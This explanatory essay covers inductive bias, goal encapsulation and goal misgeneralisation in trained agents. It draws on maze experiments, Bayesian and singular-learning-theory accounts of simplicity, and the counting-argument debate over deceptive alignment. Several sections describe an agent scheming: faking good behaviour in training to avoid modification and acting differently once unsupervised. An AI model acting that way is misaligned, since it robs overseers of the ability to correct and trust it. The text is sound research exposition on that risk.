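# Inductive biases and the separateness of goals in trained AI agents

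## What are inductive biases and encapsulated goals?

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a training process prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It influences which goal a trained agent ends up with. Goal encapsulation is the degree to which an engineer could change the agent's goal without changing its knowledge, skills and habits, and vice versa. Both affect how the agent will behave in situations its training did not cover.

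Inductive bias is a standard term, but goal encapsulation has no agreed definition or metric. The closest published idea is in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training.

### Training by reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each move an agent could make. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent in an environment, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens there. A training method called gradient descent then repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the well-rewarded actions more likely. The trained network is the agent's policy, the rule that turns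 its observations into actions. Reward is used to adjust the weights during training, but the policy runs without it afterwards.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of this kind in a simple world. Each agent sees an image of an 8×8 maze containing an object, such as a red cross, and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives −0.1, and a run ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. An agent that reaches the cross on its sixth step receives a total of 0.5, and one that never reaches it receives −20. Each stage of training lasted three million steps, with a new maze for every run.

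*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail out of distribution, in situations that differ from those in training. In capability misgeneralisation, the agent becomes incompetent and, for example, bumps into walls or wanders. In goal misgeneralisation, it stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes happens to be red. Engineers then move it to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may navigate reliably to the blue doors or to the red objects, and its training record is the same in either case.

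### Inductive bias and its sources

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell's point was that consistency is never enough, because many rules fit any finite set of examples. A learner that didn't choose among them could only repeat the examples back. Bias in this sense is not a defect, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a learner could be biased towards a rule that fits all the examples and gets every new case wrong.

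*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) illustrates inductive bias with a program that can only fit equations of the form y = Ax + B. The program needs just two data points to get a linear relationship exactly right, but if the true relationship is y = x², it predicts poorly however much data it receives. This bias comes from the form of the model and is easy to see. A neural network's bias has several sources, and researchers do not fully understand all of them.

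*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces inductive bias to the architecture, the training algorithm and the handling of the training data. For a trained agent one can be more specific:

- Architecture. Brown and Young's agents used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Outside training, the shape of the training object tended to drive their choices more strongly than its colour, in line with earlier work on such networks.
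- Initialisation. The weights start at random values, and two runs that differ only in those values can end in different places.
- Optimiser. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it favours solutions that it can reach through a series of improvements. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. A penalty on large weights adds a further preference, for simple solutions.
- Data and their order. When two successive training objects shared a colour or a shape, Brown and Young found that swapping the order of the stages could significantly change which objects the agent favoured at the end.
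- Pretraining. A large language model has already learned to predict great quantities of text before any reward arrives, and it brings the concepts from that stage with it.

How these pressures combine to favour one goal over another is a separate question, and the answer also depends on what one means by "goal".

### Three meanings of "goal"

In the weakest sense, a goal is a pattern that predicts behaviour. Brown and Young put their trained agents in mazes with two objects, 276 different pairs in all, and counted which object each agent reached first over 100 runs per pair. They then gave every object a score, so that the chance of an agent choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between the two scores:

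P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly coherent, even though training had not required them to be. The scores do not show what happens inside the network.

Hubinger and colleagues call a goal in this sense the behavioural objective, meaning the objective one would infer by working backwards perfectly from everything the system does. They show that even a bottle cap has one, since it keeps water in a bottle and one can always describe it as "optimising" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Such a description explains nothing, but a behavioural goal becomes informative when a short description covers many different situations, and only then.

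Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it meets three conditions. It internally represents outcomes, meaning high-level features of the environment that its behaviour could influence. It also internally represents which plans would lead to which outcomes. And it consistently uses both kinds of representation to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. A system with a separate planning module could meet these conditions, and so could a single network with its representations and planning spread through its weights. Ngo and colleagues described how far existing policies meet the conditions as an important open question.

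Hubinger and colleagues set the strictest condition. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. They call a trained network that does this a "mesa-optimiser" and its objective a "mesa-objective", as opposed to the "base objective" on which engineers trained it. By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs.

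They express the relation between the two objectives as one maximisation inside another. In the outer one, training searches for the weights whose policy scores highest on the base objective. In the inner one, that policy is the one that scores highest on the mesa-objective, assuming for simplicity that the agent optimises perfectly. The outer maximisation doesn't include the mesa-objective; training selects on what the agent does, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same actions during training earn the same reward.

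Not everyone agrees that it makes sense to search for the agent's "real" goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic approaches, and finds conceptual and technical problems in a recent behavioural definition. The objection is strongest when someone moves from one sense of "goal" to another without new evidence, for example by inferring from a good set of preference scores that a target is stored somewhere in the weights.

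### Goals written in and goals pointed to

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways the base objective can get into a network that contains a goal in one of the two stronger senses, an idea they credit to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In internalisation, gradient descent adjusts the mesa-objective itself until it matches the base objective, so the content of the goal is written into the parameters. In modelling, the agent learns about the base objective as it learns about anything else, and the information becomes part of its world model, its internal picture of how things are and what causes what.

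Once the information is in the world model, training may change the agent's goal to "point to" that information. A maze agent with a written-in goal might store the description "red cross" in its weights. An agent with a pointed-to goal might head for "whatever object the sign at the entrance shows". If the sign is changed to show a different object, the second agent will head for that object, even though its goal is the same.

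Pointed-to goals complicate any simple test of encapsulation, because a change in the agent's beliefs alters what it pursues in practice. One can reasonably hold that the goal has not changed, since the pointer is the same, but an engineer who compares only what the agent pursues before and after would record a new goal.

The third possibility, which worries Hubinger and colleagues most, is that the agent knows the base objective but has no goal that matches or points to it. If its own goal extends beyond the current round of training, and it expects that poor scores would lead to its modification, it has a reason to score well for now. They call this deceptive alignment, and suggest that training may then largely stop changing the agent's goal. They argue that an agent with a written-in goal, one with a pointed-to goal and a deceptive one can all show the same good behaviour in training.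 The argument is theoretical, and in 2019 they called their work speculative.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

All of this assumes that a goal is a distinct thing with its own place in the agent. Carlsmith makes this assumption explicit, observing that discussions of AI alignment tend to divide an agent's cognition into a "goal slot", which holds what the agent pursues, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which covers its world model, its means-end reasoning, and its other capabilities. People then debate what is in the slot and treat the engine as fixed. When they imagine gradient descent changing the goal, they imagine new content in the slot and the same engine smoothly switching to pursue it.

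An agent that actually divided this way would have clean goal-directedness. When goal-directedness is messy, the agent's apparent pursuit of a goal emerges from what Carlsmith calls "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires, and so on". It is hard to say which parts of such an agent are final goals, which are means, and which are beliefs or skills.

Carlsmith places humans somewhere in between. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, which suggests a general ability to reason that they can apply to many things. They also grab a cookie when passing the jar without having decided to. Acting on instinct in this way can also be useful. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, although the same instincts would lead to bad trades in another market. Limited computing resources and a limited range of tasks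 favour such shortcuts, and Carlsmith expects AI systems of roughly human ability, and even somewhat beyond it, to keep some of them.

He illustrates how values and skills mix with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal welfare. Fred has no feelings about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion slows him down and distracts him. The idea of replacing Bob's goal while leaving "the rest of Bob" unchanged may not be coherent.

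If an agent's goals and skills are messily entangled, a single small adjustment to its weights is less likely to turn a well-behaved agent into a scheming one, but also less likely to repair a badly behaved one.

Carlsmith writes that he does not feel "fully clear" on the distinction. He sees a risk of confusing levels of description, since even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that do not look goal-directed individually. As a rough guide, he uses an older contrast between flexible agents and "sphex-ish" ones (after a genus of digger wasps known for rigid routines), which stop seeming purposeful when circumstances change a little. He says this contrast is a spectrum. It also concerns how robustly an agent pursues a goal, which is a separate question from how easily one could swap the goal, even if the answers often go together. He lists confusion about goal-directedness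 among his top candidates for ways the whole alignment discussion might be misguided.

### Encapsulation in psychology

The word "encapsulation" has an older use in the philosophy of mind. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception and language depend on mental modules, and that the most important mark of a module is informational encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that an encapsulated system cannot draw on information elsewhere in the mind while processing its inputs. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Even after measuring the lines, a viewer still sees one as longer, because the visual system has no access to the knowledge that they are equal.

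The comparison with goals is useful only up to a point. Fodor's concept concerns how information flows while a system is running, whereas goal encapsulation concerns what happens to the rest of a system when someone alters one part. A goal that points into the world model, for example, depends on information from outside itself, so it is not encapsulated in Fodor's sense, but an engineer might still be able to replace the pointer and leave everything else unchanged.

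Fodor's account also fits the analogy poorly and cannot be cited in support of a goal slot. He held that central systems, which form beliefs and carry out practical reasoning, are not modular. Because any belief can in principle bear on any other, he argued, a system that forms beliefs cannot be cut off from the rest of the mind's contents. Goals are used in practical reasoning, so they fall on the non-modular side. This does not show that goals are inseparable from the rest, because a planner can draw on all its stored information and still look up its destination in one place.

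Functional dissociability, which is also on Fodor's list of features, comes closer. It means that damage can remove one capacity and leave the others nearly intact, as when a brain injury destroys the ability to recognise faces. Peter Carruthers also comes closer when he gives up Fodor's strict encapsulation and argues that complex biological systems must consist of "separately modifiable" components. His critics reply that many traits do not vary independently. For instance, evolution cannot easily change the number of lungs, because the same developmental mechanisms also produce the body's left-right symmetry. It would be similarly difficult to change a goal without affecting a skill in a network that uses the same weights for both.

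### Two maze agents

Two hypothetical agents have trained in mazes like Brown and Young's, always with a red cross as the object. Both now reach it every time, by equally short routes.

The first agent is a planner. One part of its network turns the image into a map of walls, open cells and labelled objects. Another part stores the description "red cross". A third part searches outward from the agent's own cell, marking the open cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches an object that matches the stored description. It then traces the path back and outputs the first move.

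The second agent has a large collection of reflexes, with no map and no stored description. If there is red directly above and the way is open, it goes up. If there is red to the right behind a wall, and the wall has a gap lower down, it goes down. If a corridor bends away from the red patch but the other branch is a dead end, it follows the corridor.

Now an engineer wants both agents to go to a blue ring instead. In the planner, she overwrites "red cross" with "blue ring". The same search then runs on the same map but stops at the blue ring, and this also works in mazes the agent has never seen. She can also leave the target alone and teach the mapping part that a new kind of tile is impassable. The planner will then route around those tiles, whatever its target is.

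The reflex agent has no separate goal for her to overwrite, because redness appears in the conditions of hundreds of rules. If she rewrites only the first rule, the agent will step up to a blue ring directly above it, but from most other positions it will walk to the red cross or waver between the two. If she rewrites them all, she will also have to rework how the agent responds to walls and dead ends, because training tuned those responses to the position of something red. That amounts to retraining the agent. Teaching it about the new tile is just as laborious, because she has to add that skill to the red-seeking rules one at a time.

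Real networks probably don't differ this sharply, and each agent could be changed in a way that blurs the contrast. For example, if all the reflexes took their input from a single detector for red, altering that detector would redirect them all at once, even though the agent never plans. A goal can therefore be separable without any internal search.

A planner can perform badly after its goal is overwritten, even if the goal was easy to overwrite. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search that could serve any goal with shortcuts that help only in winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging promising moves and its endgame tables would no longer be useful. Replying to a different commenter, Wentworth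 argues that many shortcuts suit an environment rather than a particular goal. For example, straight-line distance helps a search through a maze wherever the destination is. Encapsulation therefore depends partly on how much competence the planner keeps after its goal is edited, so experimenters who test for it have to measure how well the planner performs as well as which goal it pursues.

Training did not require the planner to store "red cross" or the reflexes to respond to red. Every target was both red and a cross, so a planner that stored only "cross", or reflexes that responded to the shape, would have earned the same full reward. In a new maze with a red ring in one corner and a blue cross in another, an agent that seeks red, like the reflex agent above, would head for the ring, while an agent that seeks crosses would head for the cross. If the bias towards shape that Brown and Young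 found in their networks also held here, training would more often produce agents that seek crosses, whether planners or bundles of reflexes. A planner and a reflex agent could therefore share an inductive bias and still differ completely in how separate their goals are from their skills.

### Why alignment researchers ask both questions

Inductive bias matters to alignment because it helps determine what an agent will pursue when its training doesn't settle the question. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several rival predictions about powerful AI systems: they will value reward itself, have a collection of motives tied to particular contexts, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Supporters of each prediction can give the same justification, that an agent with such motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. If all these motives fit the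 rewarded behaviour, something else must determine which ones the agent develops.

Encapsulation matters because it affects whether anyone could find and correct an unwanted goal. Improving an agent's general competence will not correct the goal. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy with one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that rates those results. If the ratings are wrong, better predictions only help the agent reach the wrong outcome.

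Wentworth proposes correcting the goal directly. Researchers would find the agent's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find its internal search process, and direct the search at that concept. The plan assumes that both the concept and the search process exist in usable form. One commenter doubts this, expecting trained systems to rely heavily on task-specific heuristics, with search in a minor role. Wentworth acknowledges that even if the assumptions hold, researchers would still have to choose the right target, and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous in a superintelligent system.

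## Why does training produce one goal rather than another that fits the data equally well?

When two goals earn the same reward in every training maze, which one the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process. Most of the theory of that bias is about functions, where a function is the complete list of outputs a network would give for every possible input. Two agents whose goals differ in the behavioural sense must compute different functions, because they act differently in some situation. The theory therefore bears on goals, but only indirectly, since a great many slightly different functions could all count as heading for the red cross.

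### The prior over functions

Imagine setting all of a network's weights at random, with no training, and noting which function it happens to compute. Over many repetitions some functions will come up far more often than others. The share of random networks that compute a function f is the prior probability of f, written P(f). Now discard every network that gets any training example wrong. Bayes' rule gives the probability of f among the networks that remain, which is called the posterior:

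P(f | data) = P(data | f) × P(f) / P(data)

The term P(data | f) is 1 if f fits every example and 0 otherwise. P(data) is the combined prior of all the functions that fit, so it is the same for every f. Among functions that fit the data, the posterior is therefore proportional to the prior. Suppose that three random networks in a million seek crosses and one in a million seeks red things. If every target in the training mazes is a red cross, both kinds fit the data, and the cross-seekers still outnumber the red-seekers by three to one.

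In practice, engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step of gradient descent from a small batch of examples, rather than by this lottery. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd, and stopped as soon as it got them all right. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images and treated each possible list of 100 answers as one function. A large enough network could fit the training images and still produce any of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists. They repeated the training a million times from fresh random weights. To estimate the Bayesian posterior, they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that random networks approach as they become very wide.

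The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the training runs and 90% of the posterior. Each function's probability under training usually agreed with its posterior probability to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fits the data has a probability of about 10^−30. Networks trained by SGD misclassified 1.88% of the new images on average, against 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training, in how weights map to functions, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings has a second-order effect.

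This is good evidence about classifiers, but it does not fully address goals. The 100 new images came from the same collection as the training images, whereas two goals that fit the training data lead to different behavior only in situations unlike those in training. A second-order difference might also decide between two goals with similar priors.

### Why simple functions win

Functions with a high prior tend to be simple. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gave early evidence for this. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) worked out how strong the bias has to be. They studied functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so one can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and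 ones, and there are 2^128 functions. They measured a function's complexity, K, as roughly the length of its string after compression. A function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses to almost nothing, while a string made by tossing coins hardly compresses at all.

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so nearly all functions are complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions fitting half of the 128 inputs would have about 2 × 10^19 to choose from. When Mingard and colleagues simulated such a learner, it did no better than chance on the other half. But in an ordinary network, the prior probability of any single function falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The training data can then determine the level the network reaches.

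The researchers weakened this bias to show that it was responsible for good generalisation. In one type of network, larger random starting weights make complex functions more common. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this no longer offset the huge number of complex functions. After training, these networks did significantly worse than the original ones on unseen inputs when the true function was simple. Both kinds did badly when it was very complex, so a bias towards simplicity helps only if the true function is simple.

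Mingard, Rees and colleagues saw the same pattern on two standard image collections in the 2023 preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, though the networks they used there were too large for the full calculation. They also cautioned that SGD may add other useful biases, and that large models such as GPT-4 probably depend heavily on biases well beyond simplicity.

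The preference for simple functions also varies between neural networks. It depends heavily on the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input before passing the result on. The most familiar, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues examined networks with random weights and found that the bias towards simplicity depends on common components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which let a signal skip layers) and layer normalisation (which rescales signals between layers). ReLU networks kept this bias at any depth and any size of weights. With other activation functions, the researchers could strengthen or weaken it, and with one unusual design they could avoid it altogether. They also found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, produce simple sequences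 when their weights are random, and that changes to the architecture alter this too.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design activation functions for particular tasks. For image classification, it produced functions almost identical to the standard ones. For several other tasks, it found functions that made networks favour more complex solutions and perform better. An engineer who picks an architecture therefore also picks a prior, usually without knowing what it implies for goals.

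### A simple goal may be the wrong one

A preference for simplicity can lead training to the wrong goal. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in training. The paper suggests distrusting such solutions, for example by using a small network to detect shortcuts in a dataset. An intended goal such as "be honest with the user" is much harder to specify than "say what raters approve of", and the two would lead to the same answer in most training examples.

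It is also hard to say in advance which of two goals is simpler. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a network that is trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. He says the network always turns out to have learned the colour, which is easier for gradient descent to find. Brown and Young's maze agents, however, tended to follow shape over colour. The two results come from different networks and tasks, but they suggest that an intuitive idea of simplicity does not reliably predict which goal a network will learn.

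For the seven-input functions, simplicity had an exact meaning because the outputs formed a string that a program could compress. An agent's goal has no such standard description, so its simplicity depends on the concepts the agent already has. "Get gold coins" is a short addition to what an agent knows if it already has the concept of a gold coin, but takes longer to specify if it doesn't. Hubinger uses this reasoning to argue that an agent is unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, because the signal is usually complicated to specify in the agent's own terms, whereas its model of the world already includes humans or objects. By the same logic, the concepts a language model learned in pretraining would change which goals are simple for it.

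### Free energy and the amount of data

So far a solution either fits the data or it doesn't. In practice one solution often fits slightly better while another is simpler, and some theory is needed to say how the two trade off. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, provides a formula. Leaving out smaller terms, the free energy of a solution is

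F = nL + λ log n

- n is the number of training samples.
- L is the solution's average loss per sample, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct output. A better fit has a lower L.
- λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set to stay close to the solution. A solution with a low λ tolerates more variation in the weights.
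- log is the natural logarithm.
- F is the negative logarithm of the posterior weight of the whole region around the solution, before scaling the total to 1. The solution with the lowest F is the most probable, and a difference of 1 in F multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines λ using the volume of weight settings near a solution that have a loss within a small margin ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In a network with two weights that both matter, these settings typically form a small disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If only one of the weights affects the loss, they form a strip whose area is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the disc loses 99% of its area and the strip only 90%. In classical statistical models with d weights,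 λ is d/2, and the formula then gives the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains. In neural networks, many changes to the weights don't affect the output, so λ can be smaller than d/2.

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.0001 lower per sample than solution B, but λ is 100 for A and only 60 for B. A might be an agent that seeks crosses and B one that seeks anything red, in training where very few mazes contain a red object that isn't a cross. With one million samples, A's better fit is worth 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, while B's lower λ is worth (100 − 60) × log 1,000,000, or about 553, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours B. With ten million samples, A's better fit is worth 1,000 and B's advantage has grown only to about 645, so the posterior favours A. The switch happens at around 6.3 million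 samples. Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), describe such switches as phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps from one region of weights to another near a critical number of samples.

Training examples that penalise an unintended goal may thus make no difference until there are enough of them. If no example distinguishes the two goals, L is the same for both and the nL terms cancel. The odds in favour of B are then n^40, so more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for the low-λ goal and never corrects it. In the lottery with random networks, the odds stayed at three to one because a network only had to get each answer right. Here the fit has to get closer with every further sample, and solutions with a low λ lose less of their volume as it does.

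The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning, subject to technical conditions. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that the omitted terms can also matter when two solutions are close. Researchers disagree about whether we can learn anything from the formula about gradient descent. Earlier attempts to treat SGD as a form of Bayesian sampling assumed that the loss around a solution is shaped like a bowl. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) rejects that assumption for neural networks because their solutions have flat directions, the same feature that makes λ small. There is some theoretical support for a connection. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a version of SGD with deliberately added random noise, which engineers don't normally use, drifts towards regions where the weights have more freedom to vary.

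The gap between theory and practice is even wider for agents, because they learn from rewards rather than correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Even for ordinary supervised learning, it describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, while the link to training by SGD is still a conjecture. The worked example is best read as showing how fit and simplicity could trade off, since nobody can yet use the formula to predict which goal a particular agent will acquire.

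### Path dependence

A Bayesian posterior is the same whatever order the data arrive in. The result of real training might depend on the order of its stages or on chance, and the degree to which it does is called path dependence. Hubinger contrasts a scenario with low path dependence and one with high path dependence.

If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution, whatever happened early on. Predicting the goal would then depend on which solution is simplest or takes the least computation to run. If path dependence is high, runs with the same data can reach very different solutions. The prediction then also has to consider how many changes to the network a given solution requires, which changes must come first, and how much each one improves performance.

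Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data, some of the resulting models performed very differently from others on new tests. In reinforcement learning, one run can succeed where another with the same set-up fails. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites networks trained on an arithmetic task, which sometimes go a long time without learning the general rule and then settle on an exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what came before. He also cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but stresses that the truth could lie in between. However, the evidence for low path dependence comes from classification and arithmetic, while agents usually get their goals from reinforcement learning, where Hubinger finds path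 dependence especially common. Brown and Young's finding that the order of two training stages could change an agent's preferences is also evidence of path dependence.

Hubinger applies each scenario to an agent trained so thoroughly that it must fully understand the intended objective to score well. He then compares the three possibilities from *Risks from Learned Optimization*: a written-in goal, a pointed-to goal and deception.

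Under high path dependence, Hubinger imagines an agent that begins with rough proxies, such as "go towards gold-coloured things". To produce a written-in goal, training would have to perfect these proxies before the agent learns much about how its training works. He thinks this is unlikely, because each improvement to an already good proxy adds less to performance, while learning about the world keeps improving it. To produce a pointed-to goal, training must replace the proxies with a pointer and then refine it. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a workable pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human raised it. To produce deception, training only has to extend the existing proxies into long-term goals. An agent that wants gold coins for ever, and understands that training could change it, immediately has a reason to do whatever its trainers want. Hubinger thinks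 this path is the shortest and improves performance the most. The comparison is conjecture, since he picks one plausible path to each outcome and acknowledges that a proper analysis would add up all the possible paths.

For low path dependence, where training reaches much the same result whatever route it takes, Evan Hubinger divides the agent into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. He compares three kinds of agent: one with the engineers' goals written in, one with a pointer to those goals, and one that is deceptive. If all three need equally good world models and search procedures, only the length of the objective differs. A written-in goal must spell out everything the engineers want, and a pointed-to goal must spell out a reliable pointer. A deceptive agent's goal can be almost anything, so the simplest one is very short, and a preference for simplicity would favour deception.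 A preference for fast computation would count against it, because a deceptive agent has to work out repeatedly that good behaviour serves its real goal.

Dividing the agent this way assumes what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness. Hubinger says he doesn't necessarily expect real models to look like this. If goals, beliefs and skills are tangled together, it is unclear what "the length of the objective" refers to, and the argument from simplicity loses its basis.

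### The counting argument

Hubinger's remark that there are more ways to be deceptive than to be aligned is an instance of a broader argument about misaligned goals. One can set it out in four steps:

1. Many different goals would lead a capable agent to score well in training.
2. Only a small fraction of them are goals that its engineers would want.
3. There is no strong reason to think that training favours that fraction.
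4. Therefore, training will probably produce an agent with a goal its engineers do not want.

The 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and nothing in particular favours the Ys, one should expect to draw an X.

Carlsmith's version is about scheming, his word for deceptive alignment motivated by a desire for power. An honest agent needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current round of training, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to score well for now. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers with high reward, so, other things being equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the argument, though he concedes it is "not especially principled".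 In that version, there simply seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope attack both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly use a parody, which applies the same reasoning to conclude that SGD should produce networks that merely memorise their training data. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while a memoriser can do anything on new inputs, so there are "more" memorisers. But in one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems generalised to new ones. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has about 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions get even half of the remaining problems right.

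Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. They cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on unseen data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on other data, and their weights were often close to those of the networks that ordinary SGD finds, which generalize well.

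They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If one applied the rule to every angle at which a die could come to rest, rather than to its six faces, one would expect it to stop on a corner quite often. Someone who divides outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a probability of 50%. Turning a count of possibilities into probabilities requires a measure, a justified weight for each possibility, and step 3 of the argument relies on an unstated assumption that the weights are equal.

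Belrose and Pope regard talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour, so they think counting goals is no better than counting functions. A defender of the counting argument could reply that goals are more fundamental, because an agent's behaviour follows from its goal. Indifference would then be legitimate for goals but not for functions. Belrose and Pope think this reply relies on the agent having a goal slot, which they doubt training will produce. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

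### Replies to the objection

Several commenters replied that the parody works only against a careless count, one that counts functions instead of settings of the network's weights. Simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights than complex ones do, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues estimated the prior over functions that this count gives. One commenter argues that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", because a short description leaves many of the network's bits free to take any value, so many different networks implement a simple kind of agent. "Pursue some long-term goal" is a shorter specification than "be helpful" because it leaves the goal open.

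Another commenter asked what the counting then contributes. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. When possibilities have unequal weights, the fact that most of them are bad doesn't by itself show that a bad one is likely. The reply was that unwanted goals still far outweigh wanted ones under every reasonable measure. Nobody in the exchange calculated this for an actual measure. The sceptic answered that similar reasoning would rule out image classifiers and language assistants, which work because networks so often generalise as people hoped.

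A better reply is that the parody leaves out deception. Memorising shows up as soon as someone tests the network on new data, and researchers have had decades to discard the methods that lead to it. A schemer would pass the same tests, because it gives the right answers whenever it believes someone is checking. Good test results are therefore strong evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against scheming. However, the commenter who makes the comparison with a coin's two sides accepts that the agent must be able to plan over the long term and deceive effectively. He agrees that if there are other reasons to rule out scheming, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

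Belrose and Pope also give reasons why the bias of real networks might work against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer supervised. They also suggest that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to implement. They make these points very briefly and don't test them on agents. The extra computation that deception requires is another reason to expect a bias against schemers, but Hubinger's argument about simplicity suggests the opposite.

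The objection refutes the claim that counting goals alone gives a probability of misalignment. It doesn't show that training favours the intended goal, because networks could succeed on familiar kinds of data with either of two goals that agree on those data. To settle this, we would need a measure over goals comparable to the one Mingard and colleagues estimated over functions. They could estimate theirs because each function was a list of 100 answers. For goals, someone would first have to decide which of an agent's possible behaviours count as pursuing the same goal, and different decisions would give different odds.

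## How is an agent's bias towards particular goals measured?

Theory cannot yet predict which goal a particular agent will acquire, so researchers run experiments, in which a goal means a pattern in the agent's behaviour. They train an agent where several goals earn the same reward, then test it where those goals require different actions. For example, agents trained to reach a red cross in a maze could be tested with a red ring and a blue cross. One agent shows only the result of one training run, so researchers repeat the training with different random starting weights and count how many agents pursue each goal. If 80 out of 100 agents go to the blue cross, the training process favours shape over colour, at least for these objects and mazes.

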